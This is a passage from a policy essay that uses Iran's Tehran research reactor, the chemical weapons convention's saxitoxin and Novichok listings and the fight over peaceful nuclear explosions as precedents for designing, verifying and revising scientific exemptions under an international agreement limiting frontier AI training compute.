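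Iran had about 1,760 kilograms of the gas at the time, enough for about one and a half bombs if enriched further. The swap would have left enough for half a bomb, so Iran would have needed months of new production before it could make one.

Politicians from several factions in Tehran attacked the plan. The government asked to make the exchange in Iran, with the fuel arriving as the uranium left. The other side refused, because Iran would have kept its uranium during the year it takes to make the fuel. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at its Natanz plant.

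Brazil and Turkey tried to rescue the swap. In the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010, Iran agreed to deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey. It would still own the uranium and could take it back if the fuel didn't arrive within a year. These terms dealt well with Iran's fear of giving up the uranium and getting nothing in return. But Iran's stock had by then grown to more than 2,400 kilograms, so it would have kept enough for about one bomb. The declaration also didn't require Iran to stop enriching to 20 percent. The Security Council imposed new sanctions the following month, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

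The same 1,200 kilograms was therefore worth much less to the other governments seven months later. While production continues, an agreement should specify how much a state may keep rather than how much it gives up.

### Why 20 percent is most of the way

Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. To reach 20 percent, a plant has to remove about 965 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 35. To get from there to 90 percent, a common level for weapons, it has to remove only about 27 more.

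Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The standard formula gives each batch of uranium a value that depends on x, the share of its atoms that are uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in:

SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the weights of the product, the leftover uranium (called tails) and the feed, in kilograms. Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 percent and the tails contain 0.3 percent. One kilogram of uranium at 90 percent then takes 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. One kilogram at 20 percent takes 48 kilograms of feed and 38.3 SWU. Making one kilogram at 90 percent requires 4.55 kilograms at 20 percent, which take 174 SWU to produce. So 174 of the 193 SWU, or 90 percent of the work, are complete at 20 percent enrichment. Tails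 of 0.2 or 0.4 percent change that share by about one percentage point.

The next table gives the formula's results for 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. The last column is calculated for a plant that performs 5,000 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Uranium needed | Time to reach 90 percent |
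|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0 | 6,060 kg | 13 months |
| 3.67 percent | 64 percent | 739 kg | 4.6 months |
| 5 percent | 71 percent | 530 kg | 3.7 months |
| 20 percent | 90 percent | 127 kg | 5 weeks |
| 60 percent | 98 percent | 42 kg | 9 days |

These times cover only the enrichment part of breakout time, the time a state would need to go from permitted activity to the banned result. They leave out the time to rearrange the centrifuges and build the rest of the bomb. They also assume that the state has the full amount of starting material and extracts the uranium-235 from it thoroughly. A state in a hurry would waste more uranium-235 and so need a larger stock.

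In 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon bomb marked at 70 and 90 percent. Those figures match how much of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium is done by 5 and 20 percent enrichment, though many viewers took them for enrichment levels.

### Five kilograms a month

Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in 2010 that Iran could make up to 5 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a month, more than three times the 1.5 kilograms he said the reactor needed.

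The reactor's history suggests an even lower need. Salehi's figure comes to 18 kilograms a year, but the 115.8 kilograms from Argentina had lasted about 17 years, an average of nearly 7 kilograms a year. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) also puts the reactor's consumption at roughly 5 to 7 kilograms a year.

Salehi may have been describing what the reactor could usefully do with plenty of fuel, rather than exaggerating. A 5-megawatt reactor running all year would consume about 2.2 kilograms of uranium-235. If its operators replaced the fuel once half the uranium-235 was gone, they would need about 23 kilograms of fresh 20 percent uranium a year. Salehi's 18 kilograms would be enough to run such a reactor about four days in five, but past consumption suggests that this one ran less than a third of the time.

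Iran's production exceeded even the higher estimate. By January 2014 it had made about 448 kilograms of 20 percent gas, containing roughly 300 kilograms of uranium, enough to last about 17 years at Salehi's rate and more than 40 at the historical rate. The average output, a little over 6 kilograms a month, was also higher than the capacity he had announced, partly because Iran had added a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

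Iran made fuel more slowly than it enriched uranium. It loaded its first home-made fuel in February 2012, two years after it began enriching to 20 percent. By then it had produced about 74 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, and a standard fuel element for this reactor holds only about 1.4 kilograms. At the start of 2014, nearly half of the 20 percent gas Iran had made was still in gas form, ready for further enrichment. Iran had converted most of the rest to oxide powder, but had made only some of that powder into fuel plates.

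The reactor's fuel needs can't explain how much uranium Iran enriched to 20 percent, just as Japan's stated research aims couldn't explain its planned catch of whales. But this doesn't prove that Iran planned a bomb. A government might overproduce to gain bargaining power, to insure against bombing or sabotage, or because its engineers had a target to meet.

### Iran's case

Iran did have a medical need. Hospitals use molybdenum-99, for example, to obtain a tracer for scans of the heart and bones. Half of it decays every 66 hours, so a country can't stockpile it and patients suffer soon after deliveries stop. DW reported that in February 2026 Ali Larijani, Iran's security chief, still cited cancer treatment as a reason for needing uranium.

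Iran could also point to suppliers that had let it down. An essay from the Stimson Center recounts that the United States persuaded the Shah's government to import fuel, and that the government then bought a tenth of Eurodif, a European enrichment company. The Europeans backed out after the 1979 revolution, and Iran waited more than a decade for financial compensation. American fuel deliveries for the Tehran reactor also stopped after the revolution.

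Iran also bases its claim on the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, so governments disagree about whether the right includes it. Iranian officials consider enrichment a matter of sovereignty as well as fuel, and a contract to deliver fuel can't settle the question of sovereignty.

In September 2011 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran would stop enriching to 20 percent if other countries sold it the fuel. They didn't accept the offer, partly because they doubted he could carry it out and partly because Iran would have kept its stock and its plants. Testing the offer might still have been the better choice, since they would have lost little by trying, and if Iran had then refused to stop, its medical argument would have been weaker.

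The history of broken contracts justifies a generous but finite reserve. Five years of fuel at Salehi's rate would be 90 kilograms, and Iran had made more than three times that by keeping its centrifuges running. A reserve of finished fuel would have protected its patients just as well.

### Fuel without enrichment

In November 2013, Iran reached an interim agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. It took effect the following January and provided for the reactor's fuel without further 20 percent enrichment. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. It still had 209 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, and it diluted about half of this to below 5 percent and converted the rest to oxide for reactor fuel. It also promised not to build equipment for turning the oxide back into gas. By July 2014, Iran had no 20 percent gas left.

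Iran kept all the material the reactor needed. The newly converted oxide contained about 68 kilograms of uranium, enough for nearly ten years at the historical rate of use, and Iran already had other oxide and fuel.

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set longer-lasting limits. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, which is enough for power reactors, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. That amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, a little over a quarter of what Iran would need to enrich further for one bomb. Iran had to turn its remaining 20 percent oxide into fuel plates, dilute it or send it abroad. Finished fuel for the Tehran reactor didn't count towards the 300 kilograms, so Iran could fuel the reactor to make isotopes without reducing the stock it was allowed to keep for power reactors.

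When the reactor needed more fuel, Iran could import it. Russia sent fuel in incremental shipments, according to Davenport. Small shipments suit this kind of exemption because the buyer never receives many years' supply at once, and inspectors can check whether each delivery went into the reactor before the next one arrives.

### Beyond anything the reactor could use

The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although Iran had been complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In December 2020, after the killing of its leading nuclear scientist, the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring at least 120 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year. At the reactor's historical rate of fuel use, each year's output would last 17 years. Legislators chose the figure to pressure other governments over sanctions. Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent at Fordow in January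 2021.

That month Iran also told the IAEA that it was working on uranium metal to design an improved fuel for the same reactor. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Works on Uranium Metal for Reactor Fuel in New Breach* notes that the 2015 deal banned the metal for 15 years because it can form the core of a bomb. The deal would have allowed Iran to make small batches after ten years, in consultation with the other parties. By August 2021 Iran had made 200 grams of metal enriched to 20 percent.

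The improved fuel may have been a real need, since many research reactors use uranium silicide, which is made from uranium metal and fits more uranium into each plate. But the Tehran reactor had run on oxide fuel for decades. Iran would have had to show what the better fuel added to isotope production and why it couldn't import the finished plates.

In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, Iran started enriching to 60 percent. It said the uranium was for targets, small plates that technicians irradiate to make isotopes. By early 2022 it had converted about 2 kilograms for that purpose. Large isotope producers elsewhere were already replacing highly enriched targets with low-enriched ones, so a less dangerous method existed.

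By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough in principle for about ten bombs, but the reactor didn't run on 60 percent fuel. Davenport also lists 45.5 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in finished reactor fuel and 184.1 kilograms as gas. The finished fuel would have supplied the reactor for six to nine years, and the gas for at least another 26.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but not the Tehran reactor. Inspectors have been unable to establish what happened to the enriched uranium.

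### The reactor in the talks of 2026

The reactor was again central to the argument when American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. According to Davenport, Iran proposed to stop enriching for several years and then resume on a scale based on the needs of this reactor and several others it planned to build. It would enrich to at most 20 percent, with up to 30 cascades (linked groups) of IR-6 centrifuges, and accumulate no enriched gas. But an unnamed source quoted in Q Radio's *iran and us compromise over nuclear stockpile* said Iran would stay "well below the 20% level". Davenport's account is probably more reliable because it draws on officials familiar with the proposal.

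Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, told reporters that the reactor was a cover for stockpiling because it had seven or eight years' worth of fuel, and that a 20 percent limit would shorten the time to a bomb by two months. Davenport, of the Arms Control Association, thinks he misread the evidence. The IAEA had recorded the fuel in public reports, and 45.5 kilograms is too little for a bomb. Iran would also have had to turn the fuel back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the plant that could do this. She adds that the time to a bomb depends on the number of centrifuges and the size of the stock as well as the enrichment level.

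The scale of the plant was a better reason for suspicion. If each cascade had about 170 centrifuges and each centrifuge performed 5 SWU a year, a rough outside estimate, 30 cascades would perform about 25,000 SWU a year. The existing reactor needed seven kilograms of 20 percent uranium a year, which takes about 270 SWU, or around 1 percent of the plant's capacity. Iran could have justified the other 99 percent only with new reactors, and Davenport notes that it has often announced reactors it never built. Even if Iran had kept its promise to hold no stock, a plant that size could also make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium in about 11 weeks. A need-based agreement would have had to allow more centrifuges as each reactor was completed, not on the basis of a ten-year plan.

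Witkoff offered to pay for Iran's fuel for ten years if it stopped enriching, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. Iran refused, and Witkoff took this as proof that it wanted enrichment for its own sake. Davenport disagrees. The United States had abandoned one agreement and had joined Israel's strikes while talks were under way. American fuel would also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block. Iran couldn't depend on the offer, so its refusal doesn't show why it wanted to enrich.

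On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that a June memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. Iran would have done this on its own soil under IAEA supervision, according to the IAEA's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak carried in Persian. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

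Inspectors have lost access to the reactor. They visited its isotope laboratory in December 2025, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that the agency still had access. But by November Iran had refused planned inspections of the reactor, according to the text on Tabnak, and inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station. The agency also doesn't know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can measure how much fuel the reactor uses, so there are no reliable figures for testing the claimed need.

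In early November, the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported a Pakistani and Qatari proposal that would let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent and dilute its 60 percent stock (Weiss, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry denied discussing any nuclear details (Sputnik, *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, 2026). Mohsen Rezaei, Larijani's successor as security chief, said Iran would not remove "a single atom" of its enriched uranium (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). On 1 December, a Qatari official said mediators were still trying to revive the talks (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

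### Allowances that follow use

An AI agreement could base each country's allowance for exempt training on the amount of computing its scientists can show they have used. Suppose a national centre trained exempt models with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year. Its next allowance might be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, split into three instalments. The inspecting body would release each instalment after checking that the previous one had been used for the declared models, much as Russia delivered reactor fuel a little at a time.

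Past use can understate need, as it may have done in Tehran. A group may have trained little because it had few chips, and a new group has no record. Drafters could give newcomers a small starting allowance and accept other evidence from established groups, such as well-reviewed proposals that the centre turned down for lack of computing time. A forecast of demand ten years ahead would not be enough.

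The same test should apply to computing hardware. If a science ministry wants 5,000 H100-equivalents for exempt training, it should list the training runs that would use them. Training a protein model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 H100-hours, so ten such models a year would keep about 640 chips busy. Like Iran's extra cascades, the other 4,360 would be lawful while idle and available in a crisis. If the ministry also wants them for climate simulations, it should have to justify them as simulation hardware and accept the checks that apply to such machines.

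A low limit on FLOP is less misleading than a low limit on enrichment. At 20 percent enrichment, 90 percent of the work toward weapon-grade uranium is complete, but a training run that has used 20 percent of the banned amount of computation has done only 20 percent of the arithmetic. The exception is a run that starts from somebody else's large model, because most of the work is finished before the run's own count begins. A limit on which weights an exempt run may start from would serve the same purpose as the 3.67 percent ceiling on enrichment.

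### Putting the result in a safer form

Iran's uranium was less dangerous as oxide than as gas, and less dangerous still as finished fuel plates, but these conversions could be reversed. According to an IAEA report quoted by Crisis Group, Iran dissolved six scrap fuel plates for the Tehran reactor, containing 0.43 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, and extracted the uranium in a form it could process further. At that weight per plate, the reactor's 45.5 kilograms of fuel would make more than 600 plates. Reversing the conversion takes time, equipment and a building that inspectors can watch.

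No form of a finished AI model is both harmless and fully useful. The closest equivalent to making fuel plates is publishing a model's results instead of its weights. In 2022, for example, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Many biologists only need to look up a structure, and nobody can resume training with only a table of predictions. Published predictions wouldn't help a team that wants to design new proteins, because it has to run the model on new inputs.

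For such a team, the weights could stay on a sealed machine at the registered facility that accepts questions and returns predictions. The facility could also delete the intermediate copies saved during training once observers finish their checks. Both steps are weaker than converting uranium into fuel plates, because one leaked copy undoes them and a person can carry it out on a small drive. Anyone reusing 600 fuel plates would first have to build a chemical plant.

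### Hosted time instead of a larger machine

The strongest test of a claimed need is an offer to meet it another way. A hospital needs isotopes and a reactor needs fuel, but neither needs a domestic enrichment plant. Similarly, a biology institute needs a trained model, but that need alone doesn't show that its country must own a machine with thousands of AI chips.

Hosted computing is the obvious substitute. The institute would send its code and data to a monitored machine in another country and get back the finished model, or access to it. Renting the 560,000 H100-hours needed for a large protein model would cost between $1.1 million and $1.7 million at 2025 prices of two to three dollars an hour, while buying 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. European scientists already share machines in this way, including LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to a consortium of European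 countries.

Hosting would also keep the chips out of reach of a government that might seize them. But the institute would depend on the host, as Iran depended on Eurodif, and might have to send patient records or unpublished data abroad. Some of the work could be done on a domestic machine too small for a banned run.

Under the Tehran Declaration, Iran would have recovered its uranium if the fuel had not arrived on time. A similar guarantee could make the offer of computing time credible. A state that gives up a larger national machine could receive a written right to build one if its hosts withheld the promised hours for, say, six months. It would be better for the state to hold contracts with hosts in two rival blocs and pay in advance for a reserve of hours, so that no single government could cut off its scientists.

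An international supplier could also help. In 2019 the IAEA opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, with enough to fuel one large power reactor, for countries that lose their supply for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Iran could not have used it, because the bank serves only states whose safeguards record is in order and doesn't stock 20 percent uranium. A computing bank could reserve part of a jointly run machine for exempt science. If it excluded every state under suspicion, it would not help in the disputes where a test of need matters most. But it could serve those states under closer supervision, since it would keep the chips and the logs.

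Hosted time mainly suits countries that don't have large machines. The United States and China could hardly rely on each other for scientific computing, and each already has far more chips than its exempt training would need. For them, the test of need has to apply to the amount of exempt training and the number of chips set aside for it.

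## Reviewing, tightening and closing an exemption

An allowance based on last year's use will soon be out of date, and the rules around it may be too. Governments have loosened exemptions whose limits got in the way of harmless work and tightened others when they found a gap or a safer method. They have also tried to close one exemption, the right to use nuclear explosions for engineering.

### Five milligrams of shellfish poison

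The Chemical Weapons Convention lists saxitoxin in Schedule 1 because the US Army had studied it as a weapon. Some negotiators preferred Schedule 2, according to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014), but they lost the argument in 1992. The 30-day notice for transfers therefore applied even to a tiny shipment for a food laboratory.

These laboratories often need saxitoxin at short notice, because nobody can predict when poisonous algae will bloom and contaminate shellfish. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) records that supplies had once arrived within days but by then could take six or eight weeks. More than 30 countries were monitoring shellfish for the poison, and they had nothing else to calibrate their tests with. Thirteen scientists signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk and that shipments of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs.

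The parties then added one paragraph to Part VI. Since 31 October 1999, it has allowed governments to notify the OPCW as late as the moment of transfer for shipments of up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes. The other rules on transfers still apply.

The new limit reflects what laboratories needed rather than what is safe. Adults have died after swallowing between 0.5 and 12.4 milligrams of saxitoxin, so a 5-milligram shipment could kill someone. But one supplier's standard unit held 0.36 milligrams, and anyone trying to accumulate a gram through 5-milligram shipments would need 200 of them, each notified. The parties therefore gave up very little by dropping the waiting period. The scientists had asked for help with urgent research as well as health needs, but the new paragraph doesn't mention research.

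The change came two and a half years after the convention entered into force, and governments then had to write it into their own laws. Finland was the first to report having done so, when several other countries were still working on it (OPCW, 2000).

A computing exemption could have the same problem. Suppose a hospital needs to retrain a large diagnostic model during an epidemic, and the rules require 90 days' notice. Shortening the notice period for previously approved types of model would solve this without raising any limit on FLOP.

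### New nerve agents on the list

The convention's list of chemicals didn't change until after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. In October of that year the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichok agents, the group that includes the Salisbury poison. Russia initially objected, according to Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok*, but relented after making a rival proposal. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

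The convention already banned the use of Novichok agents as weapons, because it bans any toxic chemical meant for that purpose. Listing them brought them under the rules on quantities, declarations and inspections. The parties listed whole families, defined by chemical structure. One entry covers every compound of a certain type with carbon chains of up to ten atoms in several positions, so a chemist can't avoid the rules just by lengthening a chain. A list of restricted training methods would need similarly broad entries, or developers would change a detail and claim the method was new.

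This was an easy case for tightening because hardly anyone had a peaceful use for the chemicals. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, the OPCW's scientific advisers found none. Australia's safeguards office asked industry and other parts of government and found no current or past interest in making them, according to ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, called the decision an important act of cooperation at a time of open accusations. The decision is weaker evidence that rivals could agree to tighten a rule when one of them had laboratories to lose.

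### Reactor fuel

Research reactors were a harder case, because scientists were using the dangerous material, highly enriched uranium, every day. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert reactors to fuel enriched to below 20 percent. By the early 2020s the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the programme, counted more than 100 civilian research reactors and isotope plants that had converted or closed. Around 70 of those had converted, including the Tehran reactor early on.

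A reactor still needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 after conversion. Fuel at 19.75 percent enrichment has to contain nearly five times as much uranium as fuel at 93 percent, in about the same space. Engineers therefore had to develop denser fuels, such as uranium silicide, and show that each reactor could run on them safely.

Reactors moved away from highly enriched fuel without a treaty amendment. The United States was the main supplier of that fuel, and in 1992 Congress allowed exports only to reactors whose operators had agreed to convert once a suitable replacement existed. Operators knew long in advance that they would have to convert, and they could keep working in the meantime.

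This approach is weak because operators of the most powerful reactors have the least to gain from a replacement fuel. Germany's FRM II, near Munich, started up in 2004 with highly enriched fuel and a licence condition that originally required conversion by the end of 2010. It missed that date, mainly because the very dense fuel needed for conversion wasn't ready. A deadline has little effect if regulators won't shut down a valuable machine for missing it.

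An AI agreement could tighten exemptions in the same conditional way. If a smaller protein model became as accurate as a large one, new projects would have to use the smaller one. But a laboratory shouldn't be the only judge of whether a substitute works, since it will usually prefer the bigger model.

### How governments tried to end peaceful nuclear explosions

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. They could not own the devices, so a nuclear power would have carried out the explosion for them and charged as little as possible, excluding the cost of research and development. The 1976 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also allowed such explosions in other countries, as the Arms Control Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET)* notes, but no country ever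 received one under Article V.

India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The name made little practical difference to its neighbours, since the same device could serve as a weapon. Within a few years, the main suppliers of nuclear technology formed a group to coordinate their export controls.

By the time governments negotiated a complete test ban in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, only China seriously defended an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. It argued that a large developing country should not give up a technology that might one day help its economy. Others answered that nobody could rule out a military benefit. An explosion used to move earth also shows whether the device works, gives its designers practice and may reveal how to build a better one. Inspectors could forbid extra instruments, as the 1976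 treaty did, but the country carrying out the explosion would still learn whether its design worked.

A state that kept using one old, thoroughly tested design would probably learn little of military value. But it would have to prove that it was using that design, which it could hardly do without showing foreigners how the device was built. By then there was almost no demand for the explosions, so few governments saw a reason to accept even a small risk.

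In June 1996, China stopped insisting that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty permit peaceful nuclear explosions, but it kept a formal chance to reopen the question. Under Article VIII, a conference held ten years after the treaty enters into force can consider permitting them. If the conference agrees by consensus, it must then recommend an amendment that precludes any military benefit. Any party could block the change, either by withholding consensus or by voting against the amendment.

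The test ban is still not in force, so the ten-year wait before a review has not begun. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in light of the test ban, which left the article's old promise in the text but without practical effect.

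The argument that defeated an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions would also rule out most large scientific training runs if drafters adopted it unchanged. A genetics institute can't prove that training a DNA model with 10²⁵ FLOP teaches its engineers nothing useful for general-purpose AI, because it almost certainly teaches them something. But unlike peaceful explosions, computing has thousands of scientists who want to use it. A more workable test would weigh a run's scientific value against how much it adds to what a hostile team could already do.

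### A fixed limit that loosens by itself

A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970. A training run of 10²² FLOP becomes more capable each year because developers find better algorithms and data. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run at the AI draft's reporting threshold matches an original run at its ban threshold, a hundred times larger, after t years:

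t = ln(100) / ln(r)

Researchers disagree widely about r. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues examined more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the necessary computation halved about every 8 months, or fell roughly threefold each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, so t could be between 2.8 and 7.8 years.

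In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other researchers combined scores from many tests and estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. They described their results as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. In a December 2025 blog post, Aaron Scher, the lead author of the AI draft, used models from 2023 to 2025 to track how quickly the smallest training run that reached each level of capability was shrinking. The median was 16-fold a year, but a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

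| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate | Time for 10²² to match an original 10²⁴ | Limit equal to an original 10²⁴ after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | Ho and others, 2025 | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At Scher's average of 60 times a year, the small run would catch up in a little over a year.

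Progress would probably be slower under an agreement. The draft would restrict research on better algorithms, and recent progress came when developers could test ideas on enormous machines and train small models on the answers of large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT also found in 2025 that much of the past gain appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than others had assumed. Exempt runs would mostly be small by frontier standards, so they would benefit less from better algorithms. All these rates describe language models, and protein or weather models may not follow them.

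A drafter can't count on slow progress. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their ban threshold to be more capable than they are now, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. Their draft would also leave runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, which gives plenty of room for experiments.

The same trend shortens breakout time at every registered facility. A cluster of 256 H100-equivalents needs 46 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After a year of progress at the slowest of the three rates, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 15 days, and at the fastest rate in about three days. An alarm set to go off after a tenth of the forbidden run would have to go off correspondingly sooner.

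Lowering the limit to keep up works only for a while. One H100 can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The limit would fall to that level in a little over three years at the threefold rate, and in fifteen months at the sixteenfold rate. Inspectors would then have to worry about single chips. This is a strong reason for an agreement to restrict some research on training methods as well.

### Four ways to revise a limit

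Which method of revision works best depends largely on what happens when governments fail to agree.

| Method | If governments can't agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The old limit stays | Allows more capability every year |
| Decision by a technical body | The body's decision stands, unless a council may overrule it | Gives experts power over other people's research |
| Fixed schedule | The limit keeps falling as planned | The planned rate may be wrong |
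| Expiry with renewal | The exemption ends and the ban applies | A blocked vote can stop harmless work |

Amending the treaty is the slowest way to change an exemption. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out two procedures in Article XV. A change to the main articles needs a special conference, a majority of all parties, no negative votes, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. Changes to the list of chemicals, and administrative or technical changes to most of the annexes, can follow a quicker procedure. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days, the parties have another 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it. If any party objects, the next annual conference decides.

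The quicker route therefore takes about a year when everyone agrees. The Novichok proposal took nearly 20 months from submission to entry into force. In 20 months, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slowest of the three rates and about 100 at the fastest. A limit revised this way might therefore be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

A technical body could move much faster. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and partly for this reason, they require only a small number of governments to approve changes. But governments might not trust a technical body to make these decisions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers letting a council of experts decide when it is safe to relax a limit on training. He points out that governments might weigh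 the dangers differently from the council, and that fear of being overruled could keep them from signing.

Finke suggests giving experts narrower questions, which would suit an exemption. The body could estimate each year how much computation it takes to match a fixed set of older models, publish its method, and adjust the limit by that amount. Experts would still argue over the answer, since published estimates range from 3 to 60, but they wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is.

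A fixed schedule for tightening limits needs no annual decision. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, sets dates by which production must fall, and the parties can tighten them without new ratification. For many years the parties granted an exemption for laboratory uses for limited periods and renewed it, removing particular uses, such as testing for oil in water, once other methods were available. In 2019 they extended the exemption indefinitely but kept the right to review it. By then they had a quarter of a century of experience with it, and the uses were small and fairly predictable, whereas an AI agreement would begin without such experience or such uses.

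### When an exemption runs out

Finke surveyed how arms control and environmental treaties end, and found none that named specific conditions that would end the whole treaty. Most run indefinitely and let a state withdraw, while a few have a fixed term. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year term with a possible five-year extension. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Governments used that extension, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has since expired.

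Finke rates a fixed time limit highly for precedent and ease of verification but low for accuracy, because reaching a date doesn't show that AI has become safer. He also worries that developers who expected a limit to lapse would spend the last months preparing for a race. He proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

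His proposal concerns the limit itself. If the limit expires, developers can train whatever they like, whereas the ban applies again when an exemption expires. A scientific group would therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors before a renewal, and a government that distrusted the exemption could wait for it to lapse. If the United States or China could veto each renewal, either could end the other's medical research by withholding approval. Renewal by majority vote would be safer, with a short automatic extension if the vote is late.

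The rule for closing an exemption also has to cover a state that withdraws from the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest large data centre took to build. But a state that has spent years assembling chips for exempt science wouldn't need to build a data centre. With 5,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than two days. Its right to exempt training should end on the day it gives notice, and inspectors should stay until the withdrawal takes effect.

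### Rules that stay still long enough to use

Scientists need to know the rules years ahead. A doctoral student may spend four years on one model, and a university that buys a cluster expects to use it for about five. If the limit on a run can drop at any time, careful groups will avoid ambitious projects, while less careful ones will rush to finish before the next review. But a limit fixed for five years creates a problem for inspectors, because by the end it may allow a model far more capable than the negotiators meant to permit.

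Changing different rules at different speeds would remove part of this conflict. Lowering the size at which a group must report a run adds some paperwork, so a technical body could do that every few months. Adjusting an alarm burdens honest users even less. Lowering the maximum size of an exempt run can destroy a project, so groups should get perhaps a year's notice and be able to finish approved runs on the original terms. Letting an approved run continue for three weeks or three months adds little danger compared with keeping the old limit open to everyone.

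The computing limit for protein models also needn't fall as fast as the limit for language models. Negotiators would lower it mainly because a cheat could use the same amount of computation to train something else. That danger is smaller where inspectors can check the data and rerun parts of the training, so the limit can stay higher for longer. Better methods may let biologists repeat last year's result with less computation, but most biologists want a better result, which they could never get if the limit fell as fast as their methods improved.

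When there is evidence of diversion, the inspecting body should be able to suspend a facility's exemption immediately, without a year's notice. The suspension should lapse after a fixed period, such as 60 days, unless a political council confirms it. Otherwise, a mistaken suspension could stay in place because nobody had the votes to lift it.

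## A worked exemption for a national supercomputer

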